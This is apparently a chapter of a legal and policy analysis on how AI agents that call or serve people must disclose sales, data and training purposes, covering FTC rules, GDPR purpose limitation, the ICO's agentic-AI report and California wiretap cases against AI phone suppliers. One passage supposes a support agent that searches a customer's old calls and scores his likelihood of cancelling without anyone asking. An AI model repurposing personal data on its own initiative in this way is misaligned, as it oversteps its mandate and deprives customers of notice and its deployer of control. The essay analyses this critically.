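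The case is a weaker precedent on purpose disclosure than its facts suggest. Political survey calls are exempt from the FTC's do-not-call and robocall rules, and the agency mainly argued that a call loses this exemption when it includes a sales pitch. The FTC accused the callers of phoning people who were on the do-not-call registry or had asked the company to stop, using recorded messages without written permission, and failing to transmit the caller's name. Its complaint did not allege a failure to state the purpose. The FTC may have chosen violations that were easier to prove, since a call record shows whether a number was on the registry.

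The rule also applies to anyone who gives a telemarketer substantial help while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking it. In this case, the FTC used that provision against the companies that supplied the callers with telephone numbers and caller ID names, and a later settlement barred those companies from all robocalling. A supplier that can read its customers' system prompts and sees a sales pitch disguised as a survey might face a similar claim.

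### European rules on commercial purpose

Under Article 8(5) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU), a trader who phones a consumer hoping to conclude a contract must disclose the commercial purpose "at the beginning of the conversation", wording that the FTC rejected. The trader must also identify itself and anyone it is calling for. A calling service would therefore have to name itself as well as the seller, which the American rule does not require.

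Article 8(5) doesn't apply when the customer makes the call. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) is broader because it covers dealings between traders and consumers in any medium. Under Article 7(2), a trader misleads by omission if it fails to identify its commercial intent, unless that intent is already apparent from the context. The omission must also be likely to cause the average consumer to make a "transactional decision", such as buying something, that they would not otherwise have made. The directive's blacklist also prohibits traders in all circumstances from creating the false impression that they are not acting for business purposes. A cruise seller that introduced itself as a political polling organisation would probably break that rule even if nobody bought a cruise.

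It is less clear whether the directive covers a trader that only gathers information, because answering a question about one's household is not obviously a transactional decision. However, the European Commission says in its non-binding 2021 guidance on the directive that a trader may mislead consumers by not telling them it will use their data for commercial purposes. On that view, the directive could apply to a support agent that collects sales leads without saying so.

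### Survey codes and AI interviewers

Researchers depend on people's goodwill, and they object to disguised selling partly because someone who has sat through a fake survey may well refuse the next real one. Under the *2026 Code of Ethics*, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) promise not to misrepresent the purpose of their research or carry out other activities, such as sales, fundraising or political campaigning, "under the guise of conducting research". In the trade, selling this way is called "sugging" and fundraising this way is called "frugging". AAPOR's *Condemned Survey Practices* says that frugging takes unfair advantage of most people's willingness to cooperate with surveys.

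Asking for money after the survey questions instead of before them makes no difference. In 2017 the Trump/Pence campaign circulated an online survey about the news media that asked for donations at the end, and AAPOR (2017) condemned it as fundraising under the guise of a survey.

The main international code for market research comes from ESOMAR, a research industry body, and the International Chamber of Commerce. Earlier editions required researchers to keep research clearly separate from commercial activity directed at individual respondents. In a draft of the latest revision, ESOMAR defined "non-research activity" as direct engagement with someone whose data has been collected or analysed, where the main purpose is to influence that person. A sales call based on someone's survey answers would fit this definition.

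Both organisations have updated their codes with AI in mind. Daily Research News Online's *ESOMAR Code Gets Major Overhaul* (2025) lists the rise of AI and the growing use of synthetic data among the reasons for the ICC/ESOMAR revision. The revised code's introduction emphasises transparency and the need for human oversight (ICC/ESOMAR, 2025). AAPOR's *Standards and Ethics* is more specific, but it deals with AI respondents rather than AI interviewers. It states that researchers should not use words like "poll" and "survey" for AI-generated data, because these words imply that people gave the answers.

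An AI agent that interviews real people passes that test because the answers still come from people. The ordinary rules about purpose apply to the researcher who uses it. If an AAPOR member has an agent introduce a sales call as a survey, the member breaks the code, just as if a human interviewer had made the call.

The codes have limited force. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise the ICC/ESOMAR code, and all ESOMAR members must follow it. But an internet provider whose support agent asks customers some questions may not belong to any research association.

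### A support call that feeds a sales list

Suppose Ben's home internet stops working and he phones his provider. An AI agent resets his router, confirms that the connection is back and says, "I have a few quick questions before you go." It asks how many people live in his household, whether he works from home and when his mobile phone contract ends. The provider adds his answers to a list for its sales team.

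The agent must disclose its sales purpose when it reaches "I have a few quick questions before you go," because the support task has ended and the sales questions are about to begin. Ben's internet already works, so he can refuse without losing anything. If the agent waits until he asks why it wants to know about his mobile contract, he will already have given two answers. It should replace its opening sentence with something like, "I'd like to ask three questions so that our sales team can offer you other services. Is that all right?"

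Whether American law requires this depends on what the provider does next.

- If the agent goes on to offer Ben a mobile plan during the call, that is an upsell and the disclosures are due when it begins. The provider could argue that it begins with the offer, not the questions. But the questions prepare the offer, and in the FTC's satisfaction example the seller must disclose its purpose before asking such questions.
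- If the provider phones Ben the next day to check on the repair, and plans to make an offer if he is happy, the disclosures are due at the start of that call.
- If the agent makes no offer and a salesperson phones a week later, the salesperson must promptly disclose the purpose of the second call. The first call contained no sales offer, so the Telemarketing Sales Rule probably didn't require the agent to mention the list.

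In the last version, Ben is least likely to work out what the questions are for, and the rule helps him least. But if the agent falsely tells him that the questions are only for improving the service, the provider has made a misleading statement and can no longer defend itself by saying it had no duty to speak.

### Purposes that the sales rules don't cover

The FTC defines telemarketing as a plan, program or campaign to induce people to buy goods or services or give to charity. Ana's recruiter isn't trying to do either. Her employer sells the pay survey, but to other companies, not to her. The rule doesn't require anyone to tell her about the survey or the stress score, or that the supplier keeps her recording to train its model. It also wouldn't require Ben's provider to tell him if it used the support call to estimate how likely he was to cancel.

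The European directives have a similar limit, since they protect consumers dealing with traders, and a job applicant is not acting as a consumer. AAPOR's code is wider in one respect, because it lists sales, fundraising and campaigning only as examples. A member who ran a "survey" mainly to collect voice recordings for a software company would arguably break it too.

Lawmakers could extend the sales model to these other purposes, but in the United States they would face a constitutional objection. When the FTC applied the rule to charity calls, one commenter argued that the government was unlawfully dictating both what fundraisers must say and when. The FTC answered that the disclosures were minimal and closely tied to helping people decide whether to continue the call. Lawmakers could probably use the same argument to defend a rule that made agents announce stress scoring, because some applicants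 would hang up if they were told. The argument is weaker for a rule about model training, because many people would accept that use without changing their answers.

It can also be hard for a company that keeps recordings to say at the start of a call how it will use them, because it may not decide until months later. A sales purpose is easier to disclose because the seller knows it before dialing and can state it in one sentence.

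## What data protection law requires about each purpose and each new one

Data protection law covers uses that a company thinks of months after a call, because its duties apply to every purpose the company adopts. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR protects applicants, survey participants and customers, whether or not the company is selling anything.

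Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. On Ana's call the controller is the warehouse company, and on Ben's it is his internet provider. A supplier that uses recordings for its own purposes is also a controller for those uses.

### Why "to improve our services" is usually too vague

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. The company has to decide on its purposes before the agent asks its first question, and describe them in enough detail for an outsider to tell which uses they include.

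Companies often write that they use conversations "to improve our services". On Ben's support call, that phrase could cover improving speech recognition, training a new model, or working out which customers would accept a higher price. Ben might welcome better speech recognition and object strongly to the price analysis, but he can't tell whether the provider plans either.

European regulators rejected this kind of wording long before AI agents took calls. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" were usually too vague without more detail. Its 2018 transparency guidelines list "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as bad practice, because the reader can't tell what the services are or how the data will help. In January 2019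 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million, partly because Google had described its purposes so generally that users couldn't understand the extent of what it did with their data.

The provider could instead tell Ben, in one sentence, that it keeps transcripts for six months and uses them to find router faults that its support agent fails to diagnose. If a manager later wants to search the transcripts for customers who would accept a price rise, the provider can't claim that this sentence covered the search.

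### What the respondent must learn when the agent collects the answers

Article 13 lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data directly from them. The list includes:

- who the controller is
- each purpose of the processing and its legal basis (Article 13(1)(c))
- who will receive the data, or what kinds of recipient
- how long the controller will keep it, or how it will decide
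- the person's rights, such as the right to object.

The controller must provide this information when it obtains the data. Ana doesn't have to ask for it or show that a purpose would have changed her answers, since Article 13 has no materiality test. The warehouse company must therefore tell her about the pay survey and the kinds of company that buy it. It would also have to tell her that the supplier will receive the recording. It can leave out only information that she already has.

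Under the GDPR, unlike fraud law, failing to state a purpose is itself a breach. Fines for breaking the basic principles or the notice duties can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator can act without proof that Ana lost money.

Besides giving notice, the controller needs a legal basis for each purpose, and the processing must be fair.

### When consent is the legal basis

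Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases. The provider can use Ben's account details to repair his connection because it has a contract with him. A bank that reports suspected money laundering relies on a legal obligation. For many other uses, companies rely on their "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the rights of the people concerned.

If a company does rely on consent, the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must at least know who the controller is and what the purposes are. Neither silence nor staying on the line counts as consent. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

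The requirement that consent be specific matters most for an agent with several purposes. If Ben's provider wants his consent to train a model on his voice and to send him offers, it has to let him accept one and refuse the other. Google's 2019 fine was partly for making users accept all of its purposes together when they created an account. An agent could ask Ben, "May we also use this recording to train our speech system? You'll get the same help either way," and then ask about offers separately. Telling him that he'll get the same help is important because if he agrees only to get his router fixed, his consent is unlikely to be freely given.

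Under the GDPR, consent is not valid for a purpose the person did not know about when they agreed. This standard is much stricter than the one most participants in Sommers's experiments applied.

### Reusing support transcripts to train a model

Suppose Ben's provider told him it would use the call to fix his connection and keep a transcript for six months in case of a dispute. Four months later, its engineers propose to train a model on two million such transcripts. Training is a new purpose because the first notice didn't mention it. The provider now has two separate questions to answer.

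An organisation that wants to use transcripts for a new purpose must check whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, unless it has consent for the new purpose or a law authorises the use. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors to consider: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and the safeguards.

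The link is close if the model will help the support agent diagnose router faults, because customers called for that kind of help. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar case involving Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider that had copied customer data into a test database after a server failure. The Court saw a sufficient link between correcting errors in the subscriber database and supplying the service that subscribers had paid for. But Digi had kept the test database after it finished the work, and the Court held that a company may not keep such data longer than the testing requires. The link is weak if Ben's provider wants to train a model that sells mobile plans, and weaker still if it wants a general voice model to license to other companies.

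The context is that Ben called a company he pays every month to get a fault repaired. He probably expects it to keep a record and learn from recurring faults. He has much less reason to expect his voice to end up in another company's product.

The nature of the data is easy to underestimate in support calls, because some callers will mention a medical device, a disability or an unpaid bill when explaining why they need the connection. Health data is one of the GDPR's special categories, for which a company needs an additional justification. If the engineers can't reliably filter out such remarks, this factor counts against them even when the new purpose is closely linked to the original one.

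The consequences for Ben depend on what the finished model does. A model that diagnoses routers more accurately hardly affects him, apart from a risk that it memorises his address and repeats it to another caller. But it could cost him money if the company trains a model to predict which customers will tolerate a price rise, and his complaint about the service might be part of the data used for that prediction.

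The provider can reduce these risks by removing names, account numbers and addresses, training on text without the audio, restricting who sees the transcripts, and deleting them on the date it originally promised. These safeguards help justify a new purpose in a borderline case, but they don't create a link between repairing a router and raising its owner's bill.

The GDPR doesn't say how to weigh the factors. On these facts, training the provider's own diagnostic model on cleaned transcripts would probably pass the test, and training a pricing or sales model on them would probably fail. The fact most likely to decide the case is whether the model's output later affects the callers, followed by whether the provider keeps their voice recordings. A provider that fails the test can ask for consent or not train on the transcripts. It could also anonymise them so thoroughly that nobody can identify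 a caller, though this is difficult with two million free-form conversations.

If Ben originally consented to the use of his transcript, passing the test is not enough to allow a new use. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, a company that relies on consent must ask for it again before using the data for another purpose.

Under Article 13(3), a controller that intends to use data for a new purpose must also inform the person before it does so, even if the new purpose passes the compatibility test. The timing matters because Ben can object before training starts, whereas removing his words from a finished model may be very hard. Changing a line in a privacy policy that he last saw when he opened the account would do little to inform him, and the 2018 guidelines call for active notification of important changes, for instance by email.

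This system's weak point is that the provider's own lawyers apply the five factors, and nobody outside the company sees the result unless a customer complains or a regulator investigates.

### Purposes that an agent forms by itself

In the transcript case, people at the company chose the new purpose, but an AI agent with a broad goal and access to company records may start using information in a way that nobody chose. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) addressed this in a January 2026 report. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* describes it as the first report on agentic AI by a data protection regulator. The report isn't formal guidance, and the ICO calls its views on data protection "early thoughts".

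In its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO notes that because an agent might do many things, companies may be tempted to define its purposes broadly enough to cover them all. The ICO wants organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of development and use, and tells them not to give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful one day. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) similarly warns its clients against broad purposes justified only by the system being open-ended.

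The ICO also expects more capable agents to create new uses of personal information on their own. They might process data in ways their developers didn't anticipate, seek out new information without the person's knowledge, or reuse information collected for a different purpose. They might also infer sensitive facts, such as a health condition, during a task that has nothing to do with health. If an agent could do this, the organisation should tell people and have a lawful ground for it, or restrict the system so that it can't.

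The ICO treats organisations that deploy an agent as still responsible for meeting their obligations, though it remarks that they may try to blame the agent for errors. Deployers may not control everything an agent does, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

Suppose Ben's provider tells its support agent to resolve faults and keep customers happy, and gives it access to all past transcripts. While Ben's router restarts, the agent searches his old calls for complaints, estimates how likely he is to cancel, and uses that estimate to decide whether to mention a discount. Nobody at the provider asked for a cancellation score, but the agent has used Ben's earlier calls for a purpose he never heard about.

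The provider would gain little by arguing that Article 13(3) covers only what a controller "intends" to do and that it never intended this use. If the score falls within the instruction to keep customers happy, the provider did adopt the purpose and owed Ben a notice. If the score falls outside every purpose the provider had set, the agent used personal data for no specified purpose, which breaks Article 5(1)(b). Webber adds in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* that this kind of drift can change the legal basis for the processing, create further notice duties and, where the risk to people is high, require a formal impact assessment.

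An agent can take unplanned steps without starting a new purpose. To repair Ben's connection, it may decide to check for an outage on his street or read the notes from an engineer's visit. Both steps still serve the repair. A new purpose begins when the agent can no longer honestly answer "why are you looking at this?" with "to fix your internet".

If the agent recognises during the conversation that it is about to use Ben's information for a new purpose, it can still tell him first. It might say, "I could look at your earlier calls to see whether you qualify for a discount. Would you like me to?" The provider must already have approved the purpose and found a legal basis for it, because the agent can't adopt a purpose on the provider's behalf just by announcing it.

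Giving notice is harder when the new use arises after Ben has hung up. The agent then has to message him and wait, but nothing naturally makes an agent wait when it can process thousands of records a minute. In practice, it should not proceed until a person has approved the use and Ben has been able to read about it. Article 13(3) requires telling him before the new use begins.

The timing differs if the agent looks for information elsewhere, such as on Ana's social media profiles. Article 14 then requires the controller to inform her within a reasonable period of at most one month, or at its first communication with her if it uses the data to contact her. She could lose the job well within a month, so a deployer that wants to be fair would have the agent tell her before it searches, even though the article allows more time.

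A deployer cannot avoid these requirements with an opening notice that its agent "may use your information for other purposes it considers helpful". That notice is honest, but it names no purpose and is vaguer than wording that regulators have already rejected. A deployer can give advance notice only of purposes it has foreseen, so it has to block any others or hold them for approval.

### California's test of reasonable expectations

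The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers larger businesses that collect personal information about Californians, including job applicants. Section 7002 of its regulations starts with what the consumer would reasonably expect, while the GDPR starts with the purposes the company specified.

Five things determine those expectations: the relationship between the consumer and the business; the type, nature and amount of information; its source and how the business collects it; how specific, prominent and clear the disclosures are; and how apparent it is that other companies are involved. The last applies readily to AI agents, because a caller who hears only the provider's name has little reason to expect that one company supplies the agent, another carries the call and a third stores the transcript.

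Clear disclosure is therefore only one of five factors. A company can't make a purpose expected just by announcing it, although a prominent spoken notice would help much more than a paragraph in a policy.

Under the regulations, whether a different disclosed purpose is compatible with the context of collection depends on how strongly it is linked to what the consumer expected at the time. In the regulations' examples, using information to repair errors in a service the consumer requested has a strong link to what she expected, while using information from a cloud storage service to develop an unrelated facial recognition service has a weak one. In Ben's case, training the router model resembles the repair, and training a general voice model resembles the facial recognition service.

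Whatever the purpose, the use must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate. If a use fails these tests, the business needs the consumer's consent. California's rules lead to much the same results as Article 6(4) of the GDPR. The main difference is that in California, consumers' expectations limit even the original purpose. Under the GDPR, a surprising purpose that the company states clearly at the outset raises questions about fairness and legal basis, but not about compatibility.

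California has begun to enforce the rule. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline, which had given advertisers the titles of articles suggesting that a reader had a particular diagnosis. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that this broke the purpose limitation principle. A company that lets an outside supplier listen to calls may also face wiretap claims under different statutes.

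### Meta's use of AI chats for advertising

The largest change of purpose for AI conversations so far came from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. On 1 October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

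Meta began notifying users on 7 October, about ten weeks before the change. It said it would not target advertising based on conversations about certain sensitive topics, including religion, health, sexual orientation and political views. Users could adjust their advertising preferences, but they couldn't opt out of the change if they kept using Meta AI. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

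Meta disclosed this purpose in advance and in fairly plain terms, so it gave much better notice than a company that quietly edits its policy. But people who ask a chatbot for advice expect an answer, which has only a weak link to advertisements in another part of the app, and they tell chatbots things they wouldn't post publicly. These facts would count heavily against Meta under the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The Court of Justice had also held in 2023, in a case about Facebook, that users can't reasonably expect the company to personalise advertising with their data without their consent. Meta gave no such choice in the countries where it made the change, which may be one reason it left Europe out at first.

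For conversations after the change, Meta can say that advertising was a stated purpose from the start. A company that wants to reuse conversations that predate its notice has to justify the new purpose, but if it announces the purpose and waits, it will soon have new conversations to use instead.

### Reforms in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that would affect several of these rules. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The package isn't law, and talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected in February 2027.

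That date may slip. The groups in Parliament were still far apart in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest group had paused the negotiations. EU leaders had wanted agreement on all pending packages of this kind before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

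The important provision for model training is a new Article 88bis, which would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many already do so, but the practice is legally disputed. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, and that the right to object would apply whatever the legal basis. The member states had changed their minds about the provision, since their April draft had rejected such a rule, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

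The campaign group noyb is much more pessimistic about the article. Its *AI* (2026) argues that the article would presume companies' interests to prevail whenever they use data "in the context of AI", including decades-old chats, and that the safeguards merely repeat existing duties. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, also warns of a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarises a February 2026 opinion by the EU's data protection authorities, who saw no need for the rule. If lawmakers keep it, the authorities want more transparency, as well as clarity on the balancing of interests and the right to object.

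If noyb is right about the presumption, Ben's provider would find it easier to justify training on his transcript, but it would still have to tell him. Article 88bis concerns the legal basis, and the explanatory text in a May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), left the GDPR's other requirements and principles in place, including purpose limitation and notice. The draft would have allowed some leftover sensitive data in training sets, but not sensitive data that people entered in prompts while using an AI system. If the final law keeps that limit, the caller who mentions a medical device would have some protection.

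Two other proposed changes could affect respondents. KIberblick reports that, under the member states' position, data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people it describes. Buyers of the pay survey might then have no GDPR duties towards Ana, although her employer would. The Commission's original proposal would also excuse some organisations from giving notice when people can be assumed to know the purposes already. That exception was meant for simple relationships and activities that don't depend heavily on data, so it fits poorly with an agent that records and analyses every call.

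The UK finished its reform with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law in June 2025 and whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. It keeps the five compatibility factors but moves them to a new Article 8A of the UK GDPR, with a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible, such as detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people. Training a commercial model isn't on the list. A company that collected data by consent generally needs new consent for a new purpose. The Act also relaxes some restrictions on automated decisions, as Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* notes.

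The research provisions are the part of the UK reform most open to misuse. The Act defines scientific research to include commercial work, treats research as a compatible purpose if the required safeguards are in place, and excuses researchers from giving notice of a new purpose when this would take disproportionate effort. A company might be tempted to describe ordinary product development as research. The definition covers only work that can reasonably be described as scientific, but regulators will have to decide how broadly to interpret it.

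### Whether notice is worth giving if nobody reads it

Critics of privacy law point out that hardly anyone reads privacy notices. They are right about the long notices that companies publish online, and experiments support them. If Article 13 only requires a company to add another paragraph to a notice that Ben will never open, it protects the company more than it protects him.

Notices have some effect even when respondents ignore them. A stated purpose limits what the company may do later, because regulators and courts judge each new use against it. Journalists, competitors and campaign groups also read notices, and one reader who finds the pay survey can complain on behalf of thousands of applicants. These checks work only if the notice is specific enough for the company's conduct to contradict it, which is another reason to reject "improving our services" as a stated purpose.

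None of this helps Ana decide whether to reveal her old salary. To help with such decisions, the 2018 guidelines recommend a layered notice, which puts the most important information first and the rest somewhere easy to reach. The first layer should include the purposes, the controller's identity, the person's rights, the processing that would affect them most and any that would surprise them. When the first contact is by telephone, the guidelines allow the company to give this layer during the call and send the rest by email or as a link.

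An AI agent can do this better than a web page. It can explain an extra purpose just before asking the question that serves it: "The next question is about your previous pay. We also sell salary data to other employers, with your name removed, so you're free to skip it." Ana can't scroll past a spoken explanation, and if she doesn't understand it, she can ask. The agent can repeat it in another language or send her the full notice while they are still talking.

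Spoken notice has limits, as the FTC recognised for sales calls. An agent that recites twelve purposes before it asks about shifts will lose most applicants' attention before it finishes the list. The deployer therefore has to choose which purposes the agent says aloud, and a materiality test, though absent from Article 13, is useful for that choice. The full notice should list every purpose, and the agent should say aloud the ones that might change an applicant's answer.

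## When the agent's supplier also uses customer conversations

When Ben phones his internet provider, he may not know that another company supplies the AI agent and keeps the recording to improve its own product. American callers have sued suppliers under wiretapping laws, arguing that a company with its own use for a call is an outsider listening in. Legislators wrote these laws decades before AI agents existed, but several federal judges in California now decide whether a supplier is a lawful tool or an eavesdropper based on what else it uses the calls for.

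### How a wiretap law came to cover secondary purposes

California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967. Section 631 of the Act makes it unlawful to:

- tap a telephone line
- read or try to learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation
- use information obtained in either of those ways
- help or employ someone else to do any of this.

The last clause can make the deployer liable along with its supplier. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) puts the damages at $5,000 or more per violation, so a supplier that handles millions of calls could face very large damages.

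People who take part in a conversation can't violate section 631 by listening to it. The court in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025) traced the limits of this exemption to two California decisions. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the defendant recorded his own phone call and later played it to other people. This wasn't a violation, because each party to a call knows the other is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone secretly listen to her call with her ex-husband. The California Supreme Court distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting an "unannounced second auditor" hear it live, and said the auditor could be a person or a machine.

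Federal judges in California have used two main tests to decide whether an AI supplier is more like the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the hidden listener in *Ribas*.

Under the "extension" test, a supplier counts as an extension of its customer unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. The test comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which FullStory recorded visitors' clicks and keystrokes on Noom's website. Nobody alleged that FullStory used the data for its own purposes, so the court treated its software as a tool Noom used, like a tape recorder.

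Under the "capability" test, a supplier is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. The judge in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) based this on the wording of section 631. The third clause already covers the use of intercepted information, so requiring use under the second clause as well would make the third redundant.

Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A call is confidential if one of the parties reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The section applies regardless of what the supplier plans to do with the recording, and a company that secretly records its own calls can also violate it.

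### The pizza order in Taylor v. ConverseNow

Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza. According to her complaint, an automated voice answered, "Thank you for calling Domino's. How can I help you today?" The call had gone to the servers of ConverseNow, which supplies AI phone agents to more than a thousand restaurants in 43 states. Taylor gave her order, name, address and credit card details, believing that Domino's was the only other party to the call.

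Taylor's lawyers found much of their evidence on ConverseNow's website. The company advertised that because it processed millions of conversations a month, "our self-learning system evolves even faster every day". It also said its staff sometimes listened in to help with complicated orders and to teach the system to handle similar ones. In its privacy policy, the company said it used information to improve its ordering platform, products and advertisements.

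ConverseNow asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it was only an extension of Domino's, and that it was a party to the call anyway because Domino's had routed the call to ConverseNow's servers. It also argued that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms".

On 11 August 2025, Judge Susan Illston of the Northern District of California rejected all of these arguments. She adopted the capability test and found that ConverseNow's own statements made it plausible that it was a third party. She was also not persuaded that rerouting the call made ConverseNow a party, since customers who dial Domino's think they are talking to Domino's. On section 632, she noted that Taylor had shared her card details as well as her choice of toppings, which was enough to allege a confidential communication.

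Taylor might also have won at this stage under the extension test, because ConverseNow advertised that it actually used the calls. The choice of test matters more when a supplier says it doesn't use them.

### Ambriz v. Google and the unused ability to train

Google's Cloud Contact Center AI can answer a company's calls or help human staff by transcribing calls live and suggesting replies. Misael Ambriz sued Google after phoning Verizon, which used the service. The court dismissed his first complaint in June 2024 but allowed him to amend it. On 10 February 2025, the court refused to dismiss the amended complaint, which other callers had joined.

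Google argued that it would train its models on the calls only if its business customers permitted this, and that the complaint didn't allege any such training. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), the court held that the ability to train was enough at this stage. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the court found evidence of that ability in Google's terms, which let the company use call data for its own purposes with the business customer's permission. The court also rejected the defence that software is not a "person" who can eavesdrop, because Google is legally a person and acted through its software.

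Under Google's terms, Verizon could decide whether Google used the calls for training. Ambriz had no say in this and no obvious way to find out what Verizon had decided.

Other judges have followed the same approach. In November 2025, a court in San Diego applied the capability test to Invoca, whose software analyses companies' customer calls. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the complaint alleged that Invoca could use the calls for itself and did so. One judge, though, dismissed an early complaint against Salesforce because it didn't show that the company could do anything with customers' chats except pass them to its client. The judge let the case proceed after the plaintiff added details about how Salesforce trained its AI on the chats.

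### Lisota v. Heartland Dental under federal law

Megan Lisota phoned a clinic in the Tru Family Dental chain to ask about appointments. The chain outsourced its administration to Heartland Dental, which used a phone system from RingCentral. The system transcribed and summarised calls and analysed callers' tone of voice. Heartland used it to spot missed chances to book an appointment. Lisota said she had not known about any of this. She also alleged that RingCentral used the calls to refine its algorithms for other products and customers.

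The plaintiff in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026) sued only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts interceptions by a provider of communication services "in the ordinary course of its business". Some courts read this exemption to cover any legitimate business purpose, while others require a connection between the interception and the provider's ability to deliver its service. Judge Lindsay Jenkins of the Northern District of Illinois held that RingCentral was exempt even under the narrower reading, because it sold an "AI-powered business communications platform" and could not provide that without listening to calls and analysing them.

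Judge Jenkins decided that training algorithms on the calls was "at minimum" incidental to the service. Lisota had relied on cases in which Google and Facebook scanned people's messages to target advertising. Google had argued that advertising paid for its free email service, but Judge Jenkins thought funding a service was more clearly separate from providing it than maintaining and improving the service was.

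### Why the outcomes differ

The main reason is that the two laws require consent from different people. Under section 631, everyone in the conversation must consent, so Domino's could not give Taylor's consent to ConverseNow's listening. Under the federal Act, one party's consent is generally enough, unless the conversation is intercepted in order to commit a crime or a tort. A dental clinic that chooses an AI phone system could therefore give the only consent needed. Judge Jenkins didn't decide the case on this ground, because it was unclear whether the clinic or Heartland had answered Lisota's calls, and whether the clinic had agreed to RingCentral's role.

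The exemption for communication providers also helped RingCentral, which runs a phone service. California's wiretapping law exempts telephone companies, and the law firm Orrick (2023) says it helped get this exemption extended to internet phone services after callers sued RingCentral there. RingCentral might also have had a defence in California, though it is uncertain whether the exemption would cover training an AI. A company like ConverseNow, which takes restaurant orders, would find it harder to argue that it is a telephone company.

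Judge Jenkins's reasoning is persuasive when a supplier uses calls to improve the service that handles them. A phone system that transcribes dental appointments will make mistakes with drug names, and correcting those mistakes is part of running it. The reasoning is weaker for Lisota's allegation about other products. Judge Jenkins relied on a statement that RingCentral processed data for purposes that included "improving" its services. That statement hardly shows that each use was incidental to answering the dentist's phone. The ruling also gives suppliers an incentive to advertise products that do more analysis, because the more analysis a product includes, the more listening counts as the supplier's ordinary business.

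The capability test has a different weakness. The judge in *Javier* had a good textual argument that use shouldn't determine who is a third party, but if actual use is irrelevant, it isn't obvious why potential use should matter. *Ribas* concerned a hidden listener, and the court didn't ask what the listener could do with the conversation. Taken literally, that approach would make every outside company that processes a call an eavesdropper, even one that deletes the audio a second later. Some judges ask only whether the supplier is a separate legal entity, though Judge Illston found this less helpful.

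A better test would be whether the supplier has reserved the right to use calls for itself. The supplier and the deployer settle this in their contract before the call, so they can tell the caller. This test would cover ConverseNow, which said openly that it learned from calls. It would treat Google as a third party only on calls to businesses that had given permission. It would also give suppliers a reason to renounce uses they don't need. The capability test gives them that reason only if courts accept a contractual promise as proof that the supplier can't use the data.

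*Taylor* is better reasoned than *Lisota* on what callers should know, even if its test is too broad. Judge Illston considered whom Taylor thought she was talking to and what she had agreed to. Under *Lisota*, a supplier that qualifies for the exemption can listen to calls and train on them without giving notice. That may be the correct reading of the statute, but it doesn't show that patients expect a software company to learn from their calls to the dentist.

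### What the rulings have and haven't decided

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a plausible claim. Judge Illston therefore didn't find that ConverseNow had broken the law, that it had trained its system on Taylor's order, or that it lacked a defence.

ConverseNow agreed to settle in June 2026, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026), so no court is likely to decide those points now. The settlement isn't an admission that Taylor was right, since companies often settle cases they might have won.

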